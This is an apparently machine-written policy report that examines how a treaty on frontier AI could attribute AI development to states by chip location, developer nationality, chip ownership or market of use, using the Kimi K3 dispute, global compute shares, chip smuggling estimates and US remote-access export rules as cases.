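# Which states gain or lose under each rule for attributing AI development

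## What it means to attribute AI development to a state

Attributing AI development to a state means deciding which government is responsible for it. A treaty that limited or supervised frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, would need a rule for this, because the company that builds a model, the chips that do the computing and the people who use the result are often in different countries. An attribution rule could be based on where the chips run, the developer's nationality, who owns the chips, or the markets where people use the model. No such treaty exists yet, but there are already cases it would have to decide, such as the dispute over Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI.

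### The Kimi K3 dispute

Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July 2026 and put its weights online ten days later, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). Weights are the numbers a model acquires when it is trained on vast amounts of data. K3 has about 2.8 trillion of them, and anyone with enough hardware can download them and run the model.

On 22 July Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote on X that Moonshot had "acquired" servers with GB300 chips and had "accessed GB300s in Thailand, likely to train its AI models" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *White House*). The GB300 is one of the most powerful processors from the US chip designer Nvidia, and US export rules bar its sale to Chinese firms. A spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington called the remarks "entirely unfounded" (Chiacu, Sanders and Rozen, *US accuses Chinas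 Moonshot of stealing from Anthropics Fable*). Moonshot had not responded publicly by the next day (Hamit, 2026, *White House accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing US technology*).

Nobody disputes that Moonshot released K3 or that the weights are public. The claim that some of the training took place in Thailand is an allegation, and Kratsios himself qualified it with "likely". *Kimi K3 under fire, Part 1* (Li, 2026) describes a US investigation, not a finding. The report by Chiacu and colleagues doesn't name a data centre or an owner of the Thai chips.

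Even the law is open to argument. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best Nvidia chips, but for some years renting time on them abroad appeared to be legal, as the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export-control agency, now maintains that its rules have forbidden this since 2023.

Press reports citing unnamed sources add unconfirmed details. The Information reported that Moonshot trained K3 partly on Blackwell chips, the Nvidia generation that includes the GB300. Moonshot reportedly combined capacity from at least two Chinese cloud providers because no single one had enough (relayed in Asianet Newsable's *China's Moonshot Reportedly Seeks Access To More NVDA Blackwell Chips*). Bloomberg reported that Moonshot had an agreement with Alibaba, one of its main backers, for about 20,000 Nvidia chips. Alibaba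 denies supplying the chip model that Bloomberg's sources named but did not deny supplying chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *BABA Stock At Near Two-Month Highs*. Neither report gives the share of K3's training that ran in each country, which a treaty would need.

Kratsios also accused Moonshot of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, in this case Fable, from the US company Anthropic. *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reported that he presented no evidence that Fable's outputs had gone into K3, and that researchers disagreed about whether the timing allowed it. A Moonshot manager had already denied it, according to *美點名「月之暗面」竊取技術 指控「蒸餾」Anthropic資料*, a report from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. The charge matters less for attribution than for the dispute between the two governments, because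 none of the four rules depends on where a model's training data came from. Proof of distillation would therefore not change any answer below.

### Four rules applied to one company

The territorial rule counts AI development against the state where the chips doing the work are located. The company-nationality rule counts it against the developing company's home state, and the chip-ownership rule counts it against the chip owner's home state. The deployment-market rule counts it against the states where people buy or use the finished model, in proportion to use.

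The company nationality rule attributes K3 to China. The territorial rule would attribute to Thailand whatever part of the training ran there, if any did. The rest is harder to attribute by territory, because a Chinese cloud provider can run data centres abroad, and the report on K3's two providers, as Asianet Newsable relays it, gives their nationality but not the location of their machines.

Under the chip-ownership rule, attribution depends largely on what Kratsios meant when he said Moonshot "acquired" some servers and "accessed" chips in Thailand. If Moonshot bought the Thai machines, they count against China. If it rented them from a Thai firm, they count against Thailand. If it rented them from the Thai branch of an American cloud company, they count against the United States, which would then be responsible for a model that its own government calls stolen.

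The deployment-market rule attributes K3 to every country where people use it, in proportion to use. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese-language benchmark, lists the downloadable K3 among its open-weight models (models with published weights), so foreign researchers have noticed it, but one benchmark is weak evidence of use. No count by country appears to be public, and Moonshot could not supply the proportions because anyone who has the files can run K3 without telling the company.

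Two later deals show how the answers can change even when the developer is the same. In August, after K3's release, Moonshot signed a contract to rent 32 servers with Nvidia B300 chips in Qingyang, China, according to financing documents seen by Bloomberg. The servers' owner was a Beijing company that describes itself on its website as a drone distributor. Moonshot disputes the documents and denies doing any business with the owner (Stan, 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*). Moonshot had also contracted with a Southeast Asian provider for B300s in an Indonesian data centre, but it dropped that $150 million deal in November, after a new US rule on remote access to chips, according to The Jakarta Post's *Chinese AI firm Moonshot reportedly scraps $150m chip deal in Indonesia* (2026).

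The entries in this table are inferences from the definitions; none of the news reports makes them.

| Arrangement | Territorial rule | Company-nationality rule | Chip-ownership rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB300s in Thailand (US allegation) | Thailand | China | Unknown |
| About 20,000 chips from Alibaba (press report) | Location not given | China | China, if Alibaba owns them |
| 32 servers in Qingyang (Moonshot disputes the documents) | China | China | China |
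| B300s in Indonesia (cancelled) | Indonesia | China | Home state of the provider, whom the report does not name |

The deployment-market rule has no column because it would attribute development based on the resulting model's users, regardless of where the chips are or who owns them.

### Development and use

All four rules assume that someone has already decided what counts as development. That decision can change the totals by half.

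Computing capacity, or compute, comes from many kinds of chip, so analysts convert it into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak performance. A chip therefore counts the same whether or not it is in use.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.74 million H100-equivalents of compute at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. Some of those chips ran finished models to answer requests from around a billion users, which is called inference, and the rest were used for research and training. Epoch AI estimates from reported figures that the split was roughly even in 2025, with a higher share for research and training the year before. An even split would put about 870,000 H100-equivalents on each side, but this is only an illustration, since the split describes the whole year and the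 total is for the end of it.

A treaty that counted all of OpenAI's compute would therefore attribute about twice as much compute to a state as a treaty that counted development alone. A treaty could also count only the final training run, which produces the model a company releases, but that would miss most of the development. Epoch AI notes that in 2024 most of OpenAI's research-and-training compute went to experiments rather than final runs, and that the pattern appears at other laboratories.

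Moonshot's case shows that choosing whether a rule covers all compute or only development can also change which states appear on the list. The company reportedly trained K3 partly on Blackwell chips but relies heavily on the H20, a different Nvidia chip, to serve it, so training and serving need not happen in the same building or on chips with the same owner. It has also been in talks with at least one European data centre about clusters of 8,000 or more chips. It mainly wanted them for serving but also asked about training, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*. If Moonshot leased the chips only for serving, the European host state would be responsible for them under a territorial rule that covers all compute, but not under one that covers only development.

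The line between developing a model and using it is not always clear, because users can go on training a model after its release. Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer, in *Global AI Governance*, separate developers, who build a general-purpose model, from deployers, who adapt it to a particular purpose. They apply the same distinction to countries, and count perhaps two to four real "developer states", a great many "deployer states", and a grey zone between. Many of the hard cases involve fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data. On one reading of the EU's AI Act, even slight fine-tuning makes a company a provider, the Act's word for a developer, with duties limited to the change it made. Hacker and colleagues prefer a reading on which only changes that significantly alter the model's risks have that effect. Californian legislators would instead have treated anyone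 who spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning as a developer. That threshold is easy to apply, but it would miss a cheap modification that removes a model's safety features. Because K3's weights are public, the question of whether a modification counts as development would arise under a treaty in any country where somebody modifies the model.

### Burden and authority

If a treaty attributed the alleged training in Thailand to Thailand, whether Thailand gained or lost would depend on what attribution entails. If the treaty capped the compute attributed to each state, a Chinese company would have used up part of Thailand's allowance, and Thailand would lose. If attribution gave Thailand the right to inspect the data centre and refuse the next such customer, Thailand would gain a say over frontier development that few countries of its size have.

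Burden is what a treaty requires of a state, such as a limit, a report, an inspection or a payment. Authority is what a treaty allows a state to demand, inspect or refuse. An attribution rule only identifies the state, and the treaty's other clauses determine what burden and authority that state has.

The two can also go to different states, as with the US rule that preceded Moonshot's retreat from Indonesia. BIS wanted to stop Chinese companies from using third countries to access chips they may not buy (BIS, 2026). The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It applies according to company nationality. A licence is required for covered chips bound for a data centre anywhere in the world that gives more than a set amount of computing power to a company if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered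 in China or another listed country (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). The threshold equals about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch figure cited in The Vanguard's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 was some 2,300 times as large (calculated from Epoch AI's estimate).

So Chinese nationality triggers the rule, but the rule gives China no authority. The United States grants or refuses the licence. Data-centre operators in third countries have to do much of the work. They must find out who ultimately owns their customers, and those already serving such companies above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) observes that BIS appears to claim power over a service that non-American companies provide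 outside the United States, although BIS had earlier advised that its regulations did not cover such services. A treaty could use the same criterion but give the licensing power to the host state, China or an international body.

A state can also have authority that it has little power to enforce. It may write rules for foreign developers who sell into its market, but Hacker and colleagues point out that small states usually cannot reach the people responsible or their assets. Small states have much more power over the local companies that deploy the model.

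### What a treaty might require

Which rule suits a state depends further on the obligation that comes with it. Five are plausible, and they behave differently.

A compute limit would cap the AI development attributed to a state, either as a stock of chips, measured in H100-equivalents, or as the amount of computation in any one training run. Having development attributed to it under such a limit is almost entirely a burden for a state. Attribution also matters most under this kind of rule, because each run attributed to one state leaves another more room under its own limit.

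Reporting is much less of a burden, and it gives a government some authority, since a government that must report has a reason to demand the facts from companies. Malaysia is moving to require such disclosure without a treaty. Its trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their imports of AI chips and their power use, according to The Vanguard.

Under any attribution rule, inspectors need permission from the state where the training takes place. If a treaty held China responsible for a Moonshot training run in Thailand, only the Thai government could let inspectors into the building. A company-nationality rule with an inspection clause therefore has to bind host states as well.

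Pre-release testing means that a government or an independent body examines a model before the public can have it. The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most powerful models to do red teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. For open-weight models, the time for testing can be short, and nobody can recall copies that others have downloaded. Moonshot published K3's weights ten days after the announcement. The deployment-market rule is hard to apply to pre-release testing because a model has no users outside its developer before release, and so no market state to hold responsible, unless the treaty relies on a forecast of where the model will be used.

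States can settle a financial contribution a year late and divide it by exact percentages, which they cannot do with an inspection. The money might pay for inspectors or for help to countries that AI harms. For such contributions, it becomes practical to attribute AI development to the states that use the AI, provided that somebody can measure the use. Consumption-based carbon accounting similarly assigns emissions to the country that consumes the goods.

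## Counting by the place where the chips run

Like production-based accounting for greenhouse gases, the territorial rule records an activity in the country where it physically happens. A treaty body applying it would need to know where the data centres are and which chips they contain, but not who rents them. On current estimates, the rule would attribute nearly three-quarters of the world's AI compute to one country.

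### From a list of buildings to a national total

The treaty would first have to set a size below which a data centre does not count. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, the quantitative part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, draws on a list of European AI data centres of 10 megawatts (MW) or more, and a treaty could use the same threshold. A site just under 10 MW could support roughly 11,000 H100-equivalents, about fifteen times the amount at which the new US rule on remote access begins. This estimate is based on a planned Oracle cluster that would need about 262 MW and equal about 300,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's list of large chip clusters. A high threshold keeps the list of data centres short, but it also gives companies a reason to build several 9 MW sites, so the treaty would have to add together sites that work as one.

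Governments would then report how many chips of each model are in each building, and the treaty body would convert them to H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling, bases the conversion on how many 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second. AI needs a lot of this fast, imprecise arithmetic.

The choice of unit changes China's share by a factor of three or more. China received about 18% of the world's AI chips by number between 2022 and mid-2026 but less than 10% of the computing power, according to Banyan Hill, an investment newsletter relaying Epoch AI's data. Europe 2031 puts China's present share at about 11% in gigawatts (GW) of power but only about 5% in H100-equivalents, because Chinese chips need more electricity for the same work. The Europe 2031 figures come from a database of chip owners, so they show the effect of the unit but not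 where the chips are located. Under a treaty that limits compute, China would do best with H100-equivalents and worst with a simple count of chips.

The last step is to add up the sites in each country and assign the total to the host state. The total includes every AI chip above the threshold, whatever its use. The title of Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) indicates that the companies building the most advanced models do not use most of those chips. This total is therefore a poor measure of frontier development in a country. To count development alone, the treaty body would need usage records from operators and their customers.

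### Where the chips have gone since 2022

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, published in October 2026, estimates that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. That leaves about 18% for the rest of the world.

The estimate combines customs records, which show servers and chips crossing a border, with data on domestic production. China's own production has to be added because customs records don't include chips that a country makes and installs at home. The addition is still small. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

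Sales figures are a worse guide to location. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* describes estimates of how many chips exist, based on earnings reports and company disclosures, but the invoice for a chip may go to a different country from the chip itself. About $104 billion of Nvidia's 2025 revenue passed through its Singapore subsidiary, according to a Financial Times story summarised in seldon.report's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to south-east Asia* (2026). Counting chips by invoice would make Singapore one of the world's largest hosts.

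Customs records can overstate how many chips are running in a country. Epoch AI notes that delivered chips may take more time to install and bring online. A treaty that counted deliveries would therefore include chips still sitting in a warehouse in the host state's total.

An earlier paper, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), counted cluster by cluster and gave the United States about 75% of total performance and China 15%. The two methods agree on the United States and differ on China. Part of the difference may reflect a real change, since the United States has received most of the new chips since then. But the Federal Reserve (2026), which used the cluster data for its own charts, treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds because coverage is limited and China's computing infrastructure is opaque. A more complete list of clusters might have put China above 15%.

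The American share has been rising. The Banyan Hill newsletter, citing Epoch AI, reports that the United States received 60–63% of new AI computing power in each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. The Indian broadcaster ABP also attributes the 78% figure to Epoch AI, in ABP Live's *AI में सॉफ्टवेयर नहीं*. The figures for earlier years come only from the newsletter, but they are consistent with Epoch AI's cumulative American share of 72%. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Josh You found that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that pace, the first half of 2026 added about as much computing power as all of 2025. Weighting the yearly shares by this growth gives a cumulative American share of 72–73%, by this report's calculation.

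American firms bought almost four-fifths of the world's AI chips in the first half of 2026, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *Tech race*. That figure counts chips by who buys them, whereas the territorial rule counts them by where they run, so a chip that Microsoft buys for a data centre in Johor belongs in Malaysia's total.

Because the shares change over time, a treaty's starting date would matter a great deal. On the figures above, a treaty that froze every state at the compute it already had would have left the United States with a little over 60% of the total if it started at the end of 2024, and 72% if it started in mid-2026. The United States gains from waiting, at least as long as its share of new chips is larger than its share of existing ones.

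### The other 18%

Europe probably accounts for the largest identifiable part of the remainder. Europe 2031 assumes that Europe has roughly 5% of global AI compute, down from 6–7% in early 2025. This may be too high, because the same forecast expects about 2 GW of European capacity by the end of 2026, against about 30 GW worldwide at the start of that year. If the world total grows 2.2-fold during 2026, the forecast's figure for current growth, Europe would end the year with closer to 3%.

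The figure also includes countries outside the European Union, such as Norway and Britain. Most European AI compute is now in the Nordic countries, and Europe 2031 predicts that France, Norway and Germany will have the most by 2031. If the EU joined a treaty as a single party, its total would be smaller than Europe's, but the difference cannot be calculated from the published shares.

ABP Live gives India 1.6% of world compute without naming a source. General data-centre figures are easier to find but can mislead. Mint's *The great compute buildout* puts India's data-centre capacity at nearly 1.8 GW by mid-2026, but that includes buildings full of ordinary servers. Dividing that total by the 30 GW of AI capacity worldwide would give India 6%, almost four times ABP Live's figure.

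Taking Europe's 5% and India's 1.6% from the 18% leaves about 11% for the Gulf states, Malaysia, Singapore, Japan, South Korea, Canada and everyone else. The subtraction mixes units and dates, so this is only a rough ceiling. Epoch AI's cluster data showed Japan, Germany and France playing marginal roles in 2025. Reports on Malaysia give the number of data centres rather than chips. iG's *Como empresas de IA da China contornam sanções para obter chips* (2026) mentions 27 new data centres, 16 of them in the state of Johor. Chinese companies remotely rent some of the chips in Malaysia, but a territorial count still assigns those chips to Malaysia.

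| Host | Estimated share of AI compute now | Large sites announced |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | About 5% (Europe 2031) | Almost 21 GW in all by 2031 |
| India | 1.6% (ABP Live) | 5 GW |
| United Arab Emirates | No separate figure | 5 GW |
| Saudi Arabia | No separate figure | 3.5 GW |
| South Korea | No separate figure | 4 GW |
| Japan | Marginal in 2025 (Epoch AI) | Sites of several hundred MW |
| Malaysia | No separate figure | Sites of several hundred MW |

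The figures for announced capacity come from Europe 2031. The European entry includes existing sites and smaller projects, while the other countries' gigawatt entries cover only their largest announcements.

Most countries would have totals close to zero. The World Bank's chapter *Compute* reports that high-income countries had 97% of the capacity of the world's top 500 high-performance computing systems in June 2025. Those systems are not all for AI, and the list is not a list of AI data centres. Under a territorial rule, a poor country with neither such systems nor AI data centres would owe nothing and have no authority, however many of its people used the models.

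### Announced and installed capacity in the Gulf

The Gulf states have announced far more than anyone has shown to be running. The UAE plans a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi. Saudi Arabia has one announced site of 1.5 GW and two of 1 GW. Epoch AI's list, which dates from 2025, includes several of the projects:

- Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster for OpenAI inside the Abu Dhabi campus, with a rough completion date of 2029.
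- A 1.5 GW campus that the Saudi company DataVolt plans at Neom, with a first phase of 300 MW in 2028 and the rest around 2031.
- Up to 500 MW over five years for Humain, another Saudi company, which would begin with 18,000 Nvidia GB300 chips.

All of these were still plans when Epoch AI listed them. The estimates of national shares don't give separate figures for installed capacity in the UAE or Saudi Arabia, so they don't show how many of the announced sites are now running. In April 2026 Epoch AI judged that a prolonged crisis in the Strait of Hormuz, brought on by the war in Iran, could slow data centre construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI, but probably wouldn't derail the wider expansion.

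Epoch AI very roughly estimates that the full Abu Dhabi campus, if built, would have about 20 million H100-equivalents in 2030, about as much computing power as the whole world had in May 2026. But Europe 2031 expects the world to have around 370 GW by 2031, and the campuses planned in the UAE (5 GW) and Saudi Arabia (3.5 GW) would together make up little more than 2% of that (calculated from its figures).

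How a treaty expresses its limits matters a great deal to Gulf governments. A limit set as a percentage of world compute might leave room for everything the UAE has announced. A freeze at installed capacity would restrict the Gulf states more than the United States, because the Gulf states have signed agreements for sites that do not yet count as installed, while the American chips are largely in place.

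### What a Gulf host would owe

If OpenAI trained a model at Stargate UAE once the cluster had its full 1 GW, a purely territorial treaty would attribute the run to the UAE and none of it to the United States, although the developer is American. Epoch AI roughly estimates the site's capacity at 2.5 million H100-equivalents, more than all the compute OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

The UAE's obligations would then depend on the treaty's other clauses. Under a limit on the stock of chips, the whole cluster would count against the Emirati allowance, even in months when OpenAI trained nothing, leaving less room for development by G42, the Emirati company that is building the campus. Under a limit on the size of each training run, the UAE would have to make sure that OpenAI stayed below the limit, and stop it if it did not. A reporting clause would require the government to declare the chips,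 and perhaps the customer and the length of the run. An inspection clause would require it to admit inspectors. If the treaty required payments, the UAE would have to pay, though it could presumably recover the money from OpenAI through a fee.

In return, the UAE could gain a right to know what its tenant is doing and to refuse a run that breaks the treaty. It could also use its existing control over building permits and electricity supply on its territory. The best argument for the territorial rule is that the state responsible for a run can also send someone into the building where it takes place.

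The host's inspectors can count chips and read an electricity meter, but they cannot tell from either whether the model can help someone build a weapon. The test results and the people who understand the model may be in California, and the UAE would need OpenAI's cooperation to reach them. Its freedom to act would also depend on the conditions the United States attaches to chip exports to the Gulf.

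A host country's right to refuse also gives it little leverage if the developer can easily move to another country. If the UAE refused to host OpenAI, the UAE would lose the rent and OpenAI would lose some time. The host has the stronger position while capacity is scarce, and the developer has it while several countries are offering sites.

On balance, a Gulf host would have good reason to accept duties to report and to admit inspectors, because these impose little burden and would give it information it might not otherwise get. A stock limit would be harder to accept, because the host would have to use its national allowance on a foreign company's model and get its compensation through the lease.

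### Training runs in more than one country

A limit on chip stocks works the same way whether a company trains in one country or five, because each host counts its own chips. Splitting a training run across countries becomes a problem when the treaty regulates runs.

Under a hypothetical treaty that requires approval for any run above 10^27 operations, a developer could divide a run slightly above that threshold equally among data centres in the UAE, India and France. Each government would record about a third of the threshold, and none would ask for approval. The same thing can happen if the developer does the first stage of training in one country and a later stage in another.

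The obvious fix is to give each run a number and make the developer report its total to all the host states. That would work, but the treaty body would have to track a company across borders, losing the simplicity of counting buildings. Host governments also may not know whom to ask. According to Epoch AI's cluster list, Oracle was expected to lease a site at Abilene, Texas, and sublease it to Microsoft, which would rent it to OpenAI. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* likewise warns that a machine's location does not necessarily determine who uses it.

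Even with complete reports, three hosts would have to share one model. They can divide a payment or a compute allowance in proportion to the work done on their territory, but they cannot divide a decision to forbid the run. If the UAE approves and France refuses, the developer may move the French third of the run to Abu Dhabi, unless the treaty lets any one host stop the whole run.

### Moving to states outside the treaty

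A territorial limit raises the value of data centres in countries that haven't signed, because a company can build there and connect remotely without moving its staff. The compute-policy researcher Lennart Heim points out in ChinaTalk's *AI Diffusion Export Controls* that nobody has to be near the chips to use them.

Many governments would welcome more data centres. India's 2026–27 budget introduced a tax holiday until 2047 for eligible foreign cloud providers that use Indian data centres to serve customers worldwide, according to Mint. Malaysia expects the sector to bring jobs, up to 90% of them for local workers, according to iG. A territorial limit would count these data centres against the governments now competing for them, and staying outside the treaty would let those governments keep competing.

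A treaty among the United States, China and Europe would still leave a large amount of compute outside it. Europe 2031 forecasts that all other countries will have around 11% of the world's AI compute by the end of the decade. On its figure of around 370 GW for 2031, that would be about 40 GW, more AI capacity than the entire world had at the beginning of 2026. This forecast assumes no treaty, and a limit would push more capacity to those countries.

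Relocation takes time, though, because large data centres take several years to build and a developer also needs chips. In November 2026, after the new US rule on remote access, Nvidia told manufacturers including Dell and Supermicro to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia while it worked out how to comply, according to seldon.report. This halted new shipments to four countries that had become favourite locations for Chinese developers. Banks also withheld about $500 million in credit from a Singapore cloud company that planned to lease capacity to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok.

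The episode suggests that a territorial treaty might contain leakage if its parties agreed not to supply chips to countries outside it. That could work as long as nearly all the best chips come from companies that the parties' governments can regulate. But it would add a control on sellers to a rule that was supposed to need only a list of buildings, and non-parties would reasonably complain that a treaty they never signed restricted what they could build.

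### Chips missing from the records

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled to China by the end of 2025 (90% confidence). The median estimate is 660,000, roughly 3% of the world's compute and a third of China's. These figures cover only chips physically moved into China, not those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Epoch AI's figures imply that China acquired legally or made itself about 1.2 million H100-equivalents of compute. To show how smuggling affects a territorial count, the table adds the smuggled chips to this figure and divides by a world total of 20 million, which already includes them because someone made and sold them. The resulting shares, calculated from Epoch AI's figures, are slightly low because the world total is for May 2026 and the Chinese figures are for the end of 2025.

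| Smuggled chips in H100-equivalents | China's total | China's share of the world |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 million | 6% |
| 290,000 (low end) | 1.5 million | 7% |
| 660,000 (median) | 1.9 million | 9% |
| 1.6 million (high end) | 2.8 million | 14% |

This uncertainty matters little for the United States, because even the high end is only 8% of the world's compute. But China's share could be anywhere from 6% to 14%. A limit that looked generous based on the chips China declared could already be too low for the chips it has, and China would then have to either admit to the undeclared chips or sign a false declaration.

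Some of the missing chips may also be in another country's total. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, treats the gap as consistent with smuggling, which is weaker than proof. A treaty body that relied on Malaysian records could keep counting over $3 billion worth of servers in Malaysia after they had left, but it would count them in China if it used Chinese records.

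A territorial limit would at least give Malaysia a new reason to watch its exports. At present, a server that leaves without a declaration does the Malaysian government little harm. Under the limit, it would keep counting against Malaysia's allowance until someone found out where it had gone.

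## Counting by the developer's nationality

Under the company-nationality rule, a Chinese developer's work counts against China whether the developer rents a server in Malaysia or buys the same server after smugglers have taken it to Shenzhen. A treaty body would have less need to trace chips across borders, but it would have to find out which company is using them and which state that company belongs to. Lawyers have several tests for a company's nationality, and the choice of test for Google DeepMind could move about a quarter of the compute used by five leading American-owned laboratories from the United States to Britain.

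### Incorporation, headquarters and control

A company can belong to the state where it is incorporated, the state where it has its headquarters, or the state whose nationals hold a controlling stake in it. The usual legal starting point is the case of Barcelona Traction, a power company that operated in Spain but was incorporated in Canada. After a Spanish court declared the company bankrupt in 1948, Belgium brought a claim against Spain on behalf of Belgian shareholders, who it said held 88% of the shares. The International Court of Justice (1970) rejected the claim because the right to protect the company belonged to Canada.

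The judges attributed a company to the state under whose law it is incorporated and where it has its registered office. They noted that some governments also require a company to have its management in their territory, or their nationals to own a substantial part of it, but found that no additional test had won general acceptance. They also checked that the company's link with Canada was real. It had been Canadian for over 50 years, a much longer history than that of OpenAI, which was founded in 2015. It kept its accounts and share register in Canada and held board meetings there for many years.

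The judges also explained why ownership is a poor test. Shares in international companies are scattered and often change hands, so letting every shareholder's state bring a claim would cause confusion. An AI treaty that relied on ownership might have to reconsider a laboratory's nationality after each round of investment.

The precedent is of limited use because it concerns a form of authority. Canada could choose whether to bring a claim for Barcelona Traction. An AI treaty would also impose burdens, and founders might register in a particular country to avoid them. The International Court of Justice recognised that national courts sometimes look behind a company's legal form to stop it evading its obligations, and a treaty's definition of nationality could allow the same.

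American export rules already do something similar. The November 2026 rule on remote access classifies a company by where its ultimate parent is headquartered, a test that the United States already applied to chip exports, as WilmerHale notes. The rule also covers customers that train or provide models for a company identified this way, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). But whether a company is a foreign person under US rules depends on where it is incorporated. A Chinese developer's subsidiary incorporated in Delaware would therefore count as Chinese under the November rule but would not be a foreign person.

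The table applies the tests to one real laboratory and two invented companies.

| Company | Incorporation | Headquarters | Headquarters of ultimate parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | UK, for its British company | UK | United States |
| Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese developer | Singapore | Singapore | China |
| Venture run from Abu Dhabi, half American-owned and half Emirati-owned | UAE | UAE | No single answer |

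The ultimate-parent test seems the best of these for a treaty, because the parent can usually overrule its subsidiary and move the work elsewhere. But it handles joint ventures badly, and the British government might object to having no say over a laboratory in London.

### What DeepMind's nationality would change

In September 2026, Epoch AI published estimates of how much compute five leading developers were using in December 2025. It attributed compute to the developer using the chips, regardless of who owned them.

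| Laboratory | Median estimate (million H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

The medians total about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Under the ultimate-parent test, all of it counts as American. If DeepMind counted as British, 1.58 million, or 26% of the total, would move to the UK, and the United States would keep about 4.5 million. DeepMind's interval is wide because Epoch AI does not know how Google divides its compute among the laboratory, cloud customers and other AI applications. With the other four laboratories held at their medians, the British share could range from 18% to 36% (calculated from Epoch AI's intervals).

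Britain would then be responsible for more AI compute than all of Europe contains, so many of the chips attributed to Britain would have to be abroad. Europe has about 1 million H100-equivalents if it hosts 5% of a world total of 20 million. The British government could give orders to the London company, but Google could reassign the work to its researchers in California.

Under a compute limit, the United States would therefore benefit from a treaty that classified DeepMind as British, and Britain would have good reason to resist. But if the treaty gave the home state a right to inspect a model or refuse its release, Britain would gain a say over one of the world's leading developers, provided that Google could not escape these controls by moving the project.

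These totals include the compute that serves users, so they overstate development. They also cover only part of the world's chips. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts global AI compute at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. If the two figures describe about the same date, the five laboratories use a little over a third of that. A treaty that counted only frontier developers would leave out most of the rest.

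### Chinese developers' compute at home and abroad

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that about 2.8 million H100-equivalents are available to China, with 90% confidence in a range from 1.8 to 4.8 million. The estimate includes chips that Chinese firms bought legally from abroad, smuggled chips, chips made in China, and chips in other countries that Chinese users access remotely. The legal foreign purchases include nearly 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20 chips but total only about 460,000 H100-equivalents, because the H20 is slow at the arithmetic on which the unit is based.

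A companion article, *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, started from the work Chinese AI systems do and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The agreement is encouraging but may be partly luck. According to the first article, the figure is very unlikely to be accurate to much better than an order of magnitude, mainly because smuggling and remote access are so hard to observe.

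The compute rented abroad matters most here, because the territorial and company-nationality rules assign it to different states. A May 2026 post, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, puts it at around 670,000 H100-equivalents if press reports are accurate, and gives ChinaTalk's estimate as about 1 million. Subtracting that million from ChinaTalk's total of 2.8 million leaves about 1.8 million in China, close to the 1.9 million that Epoch AI's work on smuggling implies. The company-nationality rule would therefore raise China's total by a little over half, to 2.8 million, or to about 2.5 million with the lower figure for rented chips.

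The host states' totals would fall by the same amount. Chinese customers would no longer use up Malaysia's allowance, and China could not get around a compute limit by renting abroad.

Comparing China's 2.8 million with the 6.1 million for the American-owned laboratories understates the American lead, because the Chinese figure covers every kind of user while the American figure covers only five companies.

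To attribute rented compute to China, someone has to identify the customer and keep checking. The National Law Review says that under the November rule, a foreign data centre needs authorisation if it starts giving Chinese companies more than the permitted amount of computing power, even if its chips are already installed. If a data centre won't provide information about its customers, its supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use (Katten). A treaty could adapt this by counting rented chips against the host state until the operator names the customer, which would give host governments a strong reason to ask operators who their customers are.

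Companies could try to rent small amounts of compute from many unconnected data centres. But hiding 670,000 H100-equivalents would take almost 900 separate arrangements if each stayed under the US threshold of about 750 H100s.

If the treaty counted only development, the addition to China's total would be smaller, but nobody has published an estimate of how much smaller. A reader commenting on ChinaTalk quotes the article's caution that delays over long connections probably rule out large-scale training on rented chips, but disagrees with it. Kratsios's allegation about Thailand, if true, would be a counterexample to that caution.

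### Models by country, and the position of Europe and the Gulf

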